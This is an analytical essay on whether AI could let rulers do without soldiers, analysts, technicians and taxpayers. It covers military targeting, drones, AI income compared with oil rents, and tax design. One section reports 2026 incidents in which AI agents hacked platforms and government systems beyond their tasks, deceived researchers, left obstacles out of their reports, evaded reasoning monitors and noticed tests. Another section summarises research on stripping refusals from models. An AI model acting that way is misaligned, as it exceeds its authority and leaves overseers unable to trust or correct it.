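The US Army has reported a much larger saving of labour in intelligence work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines AI with military data, to select targets in exercises. The corps judged that about 20 people could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was assessing itself, and an exercise is easier than a war, but even if the work took 200 people, most of the analysts who might object would no longer be needed.

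Analysts who keep their jobs may not have time to judge whether they should object. In 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but knew too little about the target to have a reason to refuse.

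Checking a sample of AI's work takes very few people. If AI read FinCEN's 4 million reports a year and analysts reread 1% of them, at half an hour each, the rereading would take about 11 people. Whoever chose the sample could also keep any particular case out of it.

### Soldiers and police

Ukraine has a stronger reason than almost any other country to replace soldiers with machines, because its opponent has a much larger population. Machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, according to Livingstone (2026) in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. Drones accounted for four out of five Russian targets hit in 2025, in 819,737 strikes confirmed on video, according to Ukrainian military figures in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026).

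Those strikes took a lot of people. About 80,000 Ukrainians take part in drone operations in some way, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, or roughly one person for every ten strikes in a year. Balachuk (2026), in *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*, reports the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's claim that Russia's drone forces had 101,000 personnel in April and would grow to 165,500 by the end of the year. That estimate comes from an enemy's intelligence service, but it suggests that drones have so far changed what soldiers do more than they have reduced the need for soldiers.

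Most cheap drones still need their own operator. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Richard Drake proposes that one operator supervise many drones, setting objectives and authorising attacks while software flies them. Ukraine has begun to do this. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) describes a unit that uses a single pilot for a whole raid to save manpower.

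The saving in staff is smaller than it sounds, because people still have to load and repair the aircraft. If five bombers need five pilots and ten ground crew, having one pilot control all the bombers cuts the team from 15 to 11. But it also cuts the number of people who decide whether to attack from five to one, and a ruler who fears refusal would care most about those people.

Infantry have not disappeared either. UA.News' *Britain Must Train Half of Its Infantry to Fight Using Drones* summarises a RUSI study, which estimates that a British light infantry battalion of 561 would need about 45% of its people to work with drones if it used drones as much as Ukraine does. They would serve alongside soldiers with mortars and machine guns. Mint's *End Game?* reports that some Ukrainian units are at half strength, which limits how much drones can help them. It also reports that Ukraine has around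 200,000 deserters and 2 million men evading service. After more than four years of war and rapid invention, Ukraine still cannot make up for the people who refuse to fight.

A ruler needs less to control unarmed crowds than to fight a war, but he still needs police to search flats and make arrests.

### The technicians who keep the machines running

Data centres already run with little human help. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres, though operators could still override it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) attributes about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and significant manual intervention was needed only three times.

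A ruler would still need people to replace broken parts. At Meta's rate of hardware faults, the 500,000 H100s that could process the footage from every American camera would have about 185 faults a day. If each took two hours to repair, 46 technicians working each day could keep up. Even with electricians, cooling engineers and guards, the workforce would be far smaller than the Stasi's 91,000.

A strike by the repair technicians would hurt the ruler only slowly. Even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, the system would lose just over 1% of its chips in a month. One faulty chip can halt a training run, because all the chips work on the same calculation, but a system that reads camera footage can send that chip's work to another. The people who control the electricity or network connection could stop the system much sooner.

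Drones need technicians more urgently in a war. Drake quotes the RUSI analysts Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, who found that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. If engineers stopped work, they could therefore weaken an army within months, but they would have much less effect on a police force whose targets don't develop countermeasures.

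### Why a small group may bargain better than a crowd

A hundred technicians can have more leverage than ten thousand guards if nobody else can do the technicians' work. Suppose a ruler loses 10 million crowns for every month that either group stops work. He can train new guards in one month, but he needs twelve months to train new technicians.

| | 10,000 guards | 100 technicians |
|---|---|---|
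| Yearly pay each | 10,000 crowns | 40,000 crowns |
| Ruler's loss before replacements are ready | 10 million | 120 million |
| The same loss per person | 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| Cost of doubling their pay for a year | 100 million | 4 million |
| Yearly cost of one watcher for every two of them, at 20,000 crowns each | 100 million | 1 million |

The ruler would concede up to 120 million crowns to keep the technicians, but only 10 million to keep the guards. However, he can double the technicians' pay for 4 million. If the technicians want money, they may accept that or hold out for much more, and the public gains nothing either way. The guards are too numerous to bribe individually, so a ruler who needs them may have to offer something that benefits many people at once, such as a milder order.

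Technicians are also easy to watch, because AI could very cheaply read everything 100 people write. They may find it easier than soldiers would to agree on a plan, since they can all meet in one room, but one informer among them can betray the whole group.

The ruler can also prepare replacements. If 20 loyal soldiers learn enough to keep the machines running, even badly, the technicians' leverage falls long before anyone can replace all 100. In August 1981, nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept much of the country's air traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and non-strikers. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the strike had failed before that was finished.

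A government without such replacements may fall. In May 1974 loyalists in Northern Ireland called a general strike against a new government shared by unionists and nationalists. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and paramilitaries blocked the roads. The British army had plenty of soldiers but too few people who could run the stations, and the government collapsed after two weeks. The strikers wanted political change rather than higher pay, so money could not settle the dispute. They used their leverage against an elected government, which shows why a country might not want its protection from tyranny to depend on whoever runs the power stations.

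### When AI agents exceed their orders

Replacing a disobedient official with AI helps a ruler only if the AI does what he wants. Economists call it an agency problem when people who act for you are hard to control because you cannot fully watch them. The Qing emperors had this problem with tax collectors who charged hidden fees. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, caused similar problems.

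In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It attributed the attack mainly to the agents' attempts to understand how the test would score them. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research Australian government health spending, met obstacles and entered the Medicare statistics service and three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. OpenAI took almost three months to report the incident.

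Agents did similar things on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which nobody had asked them to do. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

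California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised hacking by their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded real unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, so the rate of about 8% does not show how often a government's agents would misbehave while processing tax returns.

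OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in internal tests. It did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company also paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, after cutting off their internet access.

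The cancellation held OpenAI back for about seven weeks, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A ruler who relied on it could be left unaware of problems, as when officials hide bad news.

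A ruler cannot threaten AI agents with prison as he can corrupt officials, but their developer can retrain every copy at once, which could change their behaviour faster than any emperor could have reformed his tax collectors. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

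The improvement may not carry over to other situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not show reliability across settings. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version of the same model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within weeks of reporting 0% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was cancelling that model's successor for exceeding its authority.

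Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so many can fail together. A ruler with dishonest officials loses some money in every district, but if he replaced them with copies of a faulty model, he might lose control of every district on the same day. He might accept that risk in a system that reads his subjects' messages, because its mistakes would harm them, but he has more reason to worry about armed drones near his own palace.

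### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An agent that exceeds its authority does not protect anyone from a ruler. It may fail to carry out a massacre, but it may also fail to deliver pensions, and it might harm more people than he ordered. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge orders it, much as soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. They are especially concerned with governments, where AI "henchmen" could do what human officials would refuse to do.

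Suppose a ruler gives each of three AI systems 900 lawful orders and 100 unlawful ones. The first system fails at 10% of each kind. The second is reliable and refuses 95% of the unlawful orders, but it also refuses 1% of the lawful ones by mistake. The third is the second system after someone has removed its tendency to refuse.

| | Lawful orders carried out | Unlawful orders carried out |
|---|---|---|
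| Unreliable system | 810 | 90 |
| Reliable system that refuses unlawful orders | 891 | 5 |
| Reliable system without refusal | 900 | 100 |

Making an AI system more reliable helps an honest government and a tyrant alike. Only a system that refuses abusive orders would hinder the tyrant more than the honest government. Developers who fix the faults of 2026 systems without also making them refuse such orders would therefore remove an obstacle to abuse without replacing it.

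AI could refuse unlawful orders more effectively than soldiers do. A soldier has to guess whether others will join him, but copies of a model that recognise an order as unlawful could all refuse it at once. They also have no families for a ruler to threaten.

Companies already train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with fraud or planning violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This protects the public from customers, but it does not show what the model would do if a government or OpenAI made the request. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if that is Anthropic itself. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company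 says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

Even a model designed to obey the law can be misled. A ruler could tell it that peaceful demonstrators were armed, or divide an illegal operation into steps that each look harmless. For example, one copy might compile a list of addresses while another books vans. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law first. Refusal would work best against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to cancel an election or to shoot a crowd that the model can see is unarmed.

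A government may reject a model that might refuse. The Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic because the company kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos. The proposal therefore needs a law requiring refusal in every model a government buys, and a court or legislature that can enforce it.

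### Who could remove the refusal

Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, sometimes for very little money. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi et al., 2023) reports that extra training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Andy Arditi et al., 2024) reports that removing one pattern from each model's internal calculations switched off refusal in thirteen open models. These models are old, and companies can screen the data customers use for extra training, but screening can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights.

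The objection therefore applies most strongly to the head of an AI company, who controls both the weights and the training. It applies less to a head of state who rents a model, because he would have to persuade or force the company to change it, or steal a copy. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can change the model without anyone's permission, though it may have to accept a less capable one.

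Secretly removing the refusal from an army's systems would be harder than removing it from one copy in a laboratory. A legislature could require several institutions to approve any change to the model, and inspectors could test the copies in use by giving them orders they ought to refuse. The inspectors would need access to the machines and a way to check that the army was running the model they tested. Testing alone may not be enough, because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

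Engineers at the company could also refuse to retrain the model or could report the attempt. They are another small group, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the data centre technicians. If AI takes over most of the research at AI companies, fewer engineers will be able to object.

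## Whether income from AI would act like income from oil

Machines that obeyed every order would still cost money, and most governments raise much of their money by taxing people who work. If AI earned most of a country's income, a ruler could tax or own a few companies, and it would matter less whether the population was willing to pay taxes. Rulers with large oil revenues are already in a similar position, so their record gives some idea of what might happen.

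### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after people. People make money for an organisation as taxpayers or employees, and they can affect whether its leaders stay in power. A state that lives on taxes gains from building schools, roads and reliable courts because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because an unhappy engineer could leave for a competitor.

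Drago and Laine then suppose that companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's jobs better and more cheaply. Companies stop hiring, and the state gets its revenue from companies that sell or use AI. Money spent on education no longer comes back as taxes, so governments spend less on it. People without wages find it harder to make demands, so governments can neglect them further. Some parents would still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

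They suggest watching government budgets for signs that the curse is taking hold, which they expect when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. However, Norway is a stable democracy with generous public services, so a budget like Norway's would be a poor warning sign.

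The argument works only if income that does not depend on people makes governments neglect them, and if AI provides that kind of income. Political scientists have studied the effect of such income for decades, mostly in countries that export oil.

### Why oil might make rulers less accountable

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, by using it for states that receive large payments from foreigners for a resource. Hazem Beblawi later added to the definition that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help produce it. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fits this definition, but income from coffee exports usually does not, because growing coffee takes many workers and most of the money goes to private growers and traders.

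*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil income could protect a ruler. He can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask what he does with their money. He can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, or pay for more soldiers and police. A country can also grow rich on oil without developing educated, specialised workers, whose skills would give them bargaining power.

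The English Parliament won power because the Crown needed its money, and the claim about taxes applies the same reasoning in reverse. But taxation does not always lead to representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

### What studies of oil and democracy found

Ross tested whether oil dependence predicted a country's level of democracy five years later, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of the economy, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He accounted for each country's earlier level of democracy, income, Muslim population and OECD membership. A rise of one standard deviation in oil dependence, which is a typical difference between countries, was associated with a democracy score 0.49 points lower. A state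 as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points.

Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs more people and pays less directly to the state. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic. When Ross added these taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, so low taxation may account for part of the harm but probably not most of it.

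Oil's harm to democracy was much smaller in richer countries. Ross used his model to predict what would happen if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year from a new oilfield. If the average income was $800, the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points, but if it was $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16.

Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that Ross did not measure, such as their colonial history. One way to account for such differences is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

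Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo extended that approach in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals. Resources appeared to have harmed democracy in only eight of them. In 19 countries resource income and democracy tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models also showed no general harm to democracy.

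Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. They pointed out that looking only at countries with oil cannot show what would have happened without it. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate. For countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year, the difference was fivefold.

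Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts, and their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite. Oil prices also rose sharply. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because the data on nationalisation are not reliable enough.

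The estimated effect of oil income after 1980 also depends on the year the effect is assumed to have begun. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. Even with the 1984 start, oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy within the countries that produced it.

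The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the intelligence curse. Oil income seems to have helped existing dictatorships survive after their governments took control of it. Andersen and Ross cite other research that found no average effect on countries that were already democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only at particular times or places. They note that the United States and Canada industrialised partly with money from natural resources and stayed democratic. If AI income had the same effect as oil income, it would do more to keep the Chinese Communist Party in power than to end democracy in the United States.

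### Norway and countries that started without its institutions

Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than sixty years before it found large amounts of oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it already had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government. These institutions could control the oil money when it arrived. A ruler who receives oil money before such institutions exist can use it to keep them from developing.

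Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. Parliament decides how much the government may spend from it. Since 2001 a guideline has limited that spending to the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes on wages and purchases. Norway is good evidence that voters can control a huge income from a natural resource, but its government has always needed the country's workers.

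In *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies*, Chirkova (2017) reports that almost all recent studies find a danger in countries with weak institutions, though they disagree on whether resources do harm on average. She lists Botswana, Chile and Australia among the successes. Venezuela shows that democracy alone is not enough to prevent such harm. It became a democracy in 1958 and took in exiles from Latin American dictatorships in the 1970s, when oil prices were high. Its income per person peaked in 1977, and oil prices fell in the 1980s. Hugo Chávez weakened its democracy after winning the 1998 presidential election. Smith and Waldner note that oil had arguably paid for the decades of democracy too.

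Some oil-rich dictators have also treated their subjects much better than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970, and he spent heavily on public services.

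Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people if the ruler had AI, because surveillance could find rebels early and drones could defeat them. A ruler who shared AI income generously could also hold as much power as one who kept it. Omanis, for example, gained better hospitals without gaining control of the government.

### How income from AI differs from income from oil

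Most oil-exporting governments own their oil, but private companies own most advanced AI. A government that wants income from AI usually has to tax those companies, which can bargain over the terms. In this respect AI resembles the oil industry before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit and oil had no clear effect on democracy. The resemblance would end if a government nationalised its AI companies, or if the head of an AI company took over the government.

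Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and they keep drilling there because the oil can't be moved. AI companies can move much more easily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. As Bates and Lien's model of taxation predicts, a government has to treat such companies more carefully than it treats people who can't leave. Data centres are harder to move, but a company can build its next one elsewhere.

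Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so Kuwait can earn money from oil even if Kuwaitis have little to spend. An AI company needs customers too, and if AI replaced most workers, fewer of its customers would have wages to spend. This gives AI companies a reason to keep people prosperous only while those people's spending supplies a large part of the companies' income. Other buyers could make up for lost household spending. Holmes, in *The AI curse* (August 2026), lists exports, government purchases, credit and payments to households as possible sources of demand. Drago and Laine add that companies could sell to one another and to very rich people with expensive projects, such as settling Mars. A single company also has little reason to pay its workers more so that they can buy from other companies.

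Oil produces income with little labour but leaves most other jobs in place. *Carbon Democracy* argues that the switch from coal to oil weakened miners, dockers and railway workers, but oil did not replace teachers or soldiers. Oil exports can hurt a country's other industries by raising the value of its currency, which makes its other exports more expensive. AI, by contrast, could replace workers throughout the economy and in government. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, while Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving.

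Oil is therefore a poor guide to how AI income would act. AI income is harder for a ruler to capture than oil income, because private companies own it and can move it. But if a ruler did capture it, AI could end his dependence on far more of his subjects than oil ever did.

### What happens when workers pay less of the tax

Workers supply a large share of government revenue today. Personal income tax and social security contributions each provide roughly a quarter of tax revenue in the average OECD country. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provided about 84% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and other investment income, so the share that comes from labour is somewhat lower.

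Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how much a government could collect from workers as their share of the economy falls:

Maximum labour tax ÷ output = labour's share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labour's share).

The most a government could collect from workers falls as labour's share, the part of national output that goes to them, shrinks. The limit also depends on responsiveness, which measures how much less people work when taxes leave them with less of their pay. If responsiveness is 0.5 and workers receive two-thirds of output, the government could collect at most 50% of output from them. If workers receive 30%, the maximum is 26%, about what all American taxes raise now. If they receive 10%, the maximum is less than 10%, and reaching it would require taxing their pay at 95%.

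Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments first move from taxing wages to taxing consumption. They estimate that raising all current American tax revenue this way would add about 37.5% to the price of everything people buy. But if most people lived on government payments, taxing what they spent would only return some of the government's own money. The rest would have to come from people with other income, chiefly the owners of AI companies and other capital.

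Later, AI systems might reinvest most of what they produced, so that little of it reached human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the AI systems' capital directly in that case. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at around 4% a year. Their advice is for a government that already wants to help its citizens, and it does not explain why a government that no longer needed them would follow it.

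To see how the change would affect bargaining, suppose a government raises 100 billion crowns a year. Workers pay 60 billion, four AI companies of equal size pay 10 billion between them, and other taxes bring in 30 billion. After automation, workers pay only 10 billion and the AI companies pay 60 billion. Tax rates stay the same for anyone who still pays.

| Event | Change in revenue if workers pay 60% | Change in revenue if workers pay 10% |
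|---|---|---|
| A tenth of workers strike for a year | −6 billion | −1 billion |
| One AI company moves its profits abroad | −2.5 billion | −15 billion |
| Better schools raise wages by 10% | +6 billion | +1 billion |
| More power stations raise AI profits by 10% | +1 billion | +6 billion |

Before automation, a government that cared only about revenue would concede up to 6 billion crowns to end the strike. After automation, it would concede up to 1 billion to the strikers and up to 15 billion to keep one of the companies. If the schools and the power stations each cost 4 billion a year, the schools would pay for themselves only before automation, and the power stations only after it. The government would still depend on others for its money after automation, but they would be four companies, which might ask for lower taxes or less scrutiny of how they used their AI.

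Automation might also make the country much richer. If total revenue rose to 400 billion crowns and workers still paid 10% of it, they would pay 40 billion. Better schools would then bring in 4 billion, just enough to cover their cost. Korinek and Lockwood note that total wages could rise or fall even as labour's share of the economy declined. Drago and Laine's argument about schools therefore requires total wages to collapse. Workers would lose bargaining power before that, because a year-long strike by a tenth of them would cost the government 1% of its revenue instead of 6%.

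### Taxing AI while votes still count

Citizens would still have some influence when AI first became capable of doing their jobs. Voters in democracies could tax AI companies, or acquire a share of them, while governments still needed workers. Irwin and colleagues argue for passing such laws before governments lose the incentive to do so. Korinek and Lockwood think existing tax systems are fairly well prepared in some ways, because many countries already tax consumption, and corporate taxes could become the basis for taxes on AI systems.

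Irwin and colleagues propose research on a token tax, which would add a percentage to the price of using an AI model. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so that it would not discourage businesses from using AI to produce other things.

The cloud company that ran the model would check how many tokens the AI company had sold. It would first try to verify the number without looking inside the model. If that failed, it could charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system. Checking is harder when people run free models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

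A token tax would raise little at today's prices. If Google had charged 10 cents per million tokens for all the tokens it was processing in May 2026, a 10% tax would have raised about $380 million a year, less than 0.01% of US federal revenue. At $5 per million, it would have raised about $19 billion, or 0.4%. If token prices fell, the revenue would fall too unless people used many more tokens. Because of the exemption for business, the tax would not cover the AI that replaced workers, although governments could still tax the goods and services that AI produced when people bought them.

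The advantage of a token tax is that companies can less easily avoid it by leaving. In the example budget, the government taxed profits, so a company could threaten to move its profits abroad. If the government taxed sales to its own residents instead, the company would have to give up those customers to avoid the tax. Countries without AI companies of their own could also collect the tax.

Drago and Laine raise a different objection, that a state which taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind states that did not. That risk depends partly on what the state taxes. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a government can tax profits above the level needed to attract investment without discouraging that investment. A company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI might earn very large profits of this kind. In practice, these profits are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for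 risk, and a company that can move may still prefer a country that doesn't tax them. Governments in an arms race may also want the companies to reinvest every dollar.

### Owning AI instead of taxing it

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay citizens from the profits. Korinek and Lockwood include such funds among the measures a country could take before automation reduces wages. They also mention promises by companies to share exceptional profits, and a plan called Universal Basic Capital, which would spread ownership of AI companies across the population.

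Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded public investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger payments, though the legislature did not approve everything he had promised. Alaskans had no secure right to the money, but they could still vote for candidates who promised it.

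Holmes worries about a society in which most people live on payments from wealth they "neither own nor govern". People who live on dividends have no labour to withhold, so they can't go on strike as workers can. If citizens owned shares individually, a government would find it harder to stop their income, and they might be able to vote on what the companies did. But poor owners might soon sell their shares to richer people, and a ruler who ignored the courts could confiscate the shares.

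Public ownership also removes a limit on the government, because private companies that pay most of its taxes can resist it by threatening to leave. Once the state owns the companies, nobody outside it controls the money. Dictatorships with oil became more durable than other dictatorships after their governments took over the oil industry. Public ownership of AI could therefore help citizens in a country like Norway but strengthen the ruler where parliament cannot stop him from spending the money.

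In *Oil to Cash* (2015), Todd Moss and colleagues propose that the state pay oil revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that people would notice what the government took and ask what it did with the money. The same could work for income from AI, but only if someone other than the government controlled the payments. A government that controlled them could deduct the tax first, and citizens would have no more power to refuse it than before.

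Democracies that act early therefore have a good chance of keeping control of AI income, since they already have courts, parliaments and voters who can punish a government. The oil evidence is much less encouraging for people who now live under a dictatorship. They cannot vote for a tax or a fund, and a ruler would have little reason to set up one he could not control.

Many democracies also have no large AI company to tax or buy. They can invest abroad, as Norway's fund does by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, but the income then depends on the governments of the countries where those companies are based. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A country that lived on dividends from American AI companies would have to consider that the American government could freeze them.

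## Whether rivalry, exit and slow change would still force bargains

European rulers had to bargain over money partly because of three outside conditions. Hostile neighbours kept raising the amount they needed. Merchants could leave and take their goods with them. Change was slow enough for a king and his creditors to deal with each other for decades, so there was a lot to lose by breaking a promise. A ruler who relies on AI may have large bills but face none of these conditions.

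### Rivalry between states

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe later grew rich and developed representative government because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman empire. Once central control had gone, rival groups "began to fight, bargain and compromise" (Stanford News, 2019). In extracts that the blogger michaelgheller reprints in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Scheidel accepts that competition could have made each European state more autocratic, as it did in China before the Qin unified the country in 221 BC. He thinks this seldom happened in Europe because power was also divided inside each state. Kings claimed authority, but lords had the soldiers, the Church had its own organisation and merchants had much of the money.

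Rivalry gave a king a reason to ask for help, but he had to bargain for it only because other people controlled what he needed. With AI, a ruler could still face rivals but no longer need to ask other people for help.

War was about as common in China as in Europe. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018) cites an estimate that early modern China fought other states in 56% of years, compared with 53% for England and 52% for France. But between 1000 and 1799, Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average, compared with 1.5 in China. European states could therefore be attacked from several directions, while most of China's conflicts were rebellions or civil wars.

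These internal threats tended to strengthen the Chinese state. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the emperor ran out of money and asked the local gentry for help. They paid without asking for a parliament, and in return he enlarged the school quotas that gave their sons a chance of entering the civil service. Several centuries earlier, the Ming dynasty had built more than 500 garrisons where rebellions were common. The areas with the most garrisons still have more government offices today.

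Reviewers of Scheidel's book accept much of his argument but doubt how far anyone can test it. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, points out that nobody has measured how much fragmentation mattered, and that scholars have studied the Middle East and India much less than China. Judging by his figures, military pressure does not seem to have determined how a state was governed. In 1695 England, with its Parliament, and France, under Louis XIV, each had about 2% of their people in the army. Prussia reached 4% in 1750 under an absolute king.

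Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, objects that Scheidel imagines alternative histories without a mathematical model to show what would have followed. But he agrees that competition makes rulers compromise, because states that cannot cooperate internally disappear and others copy the survivors. His example is Poland-Lithuania, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in the late eighteenth century. The example also counts against hoping that rivalry protects limits on rulers, because Poland's nobles had restricted their king more tightly than almost any others in Europe, and all three of the states that took the country were absolute monarchies.

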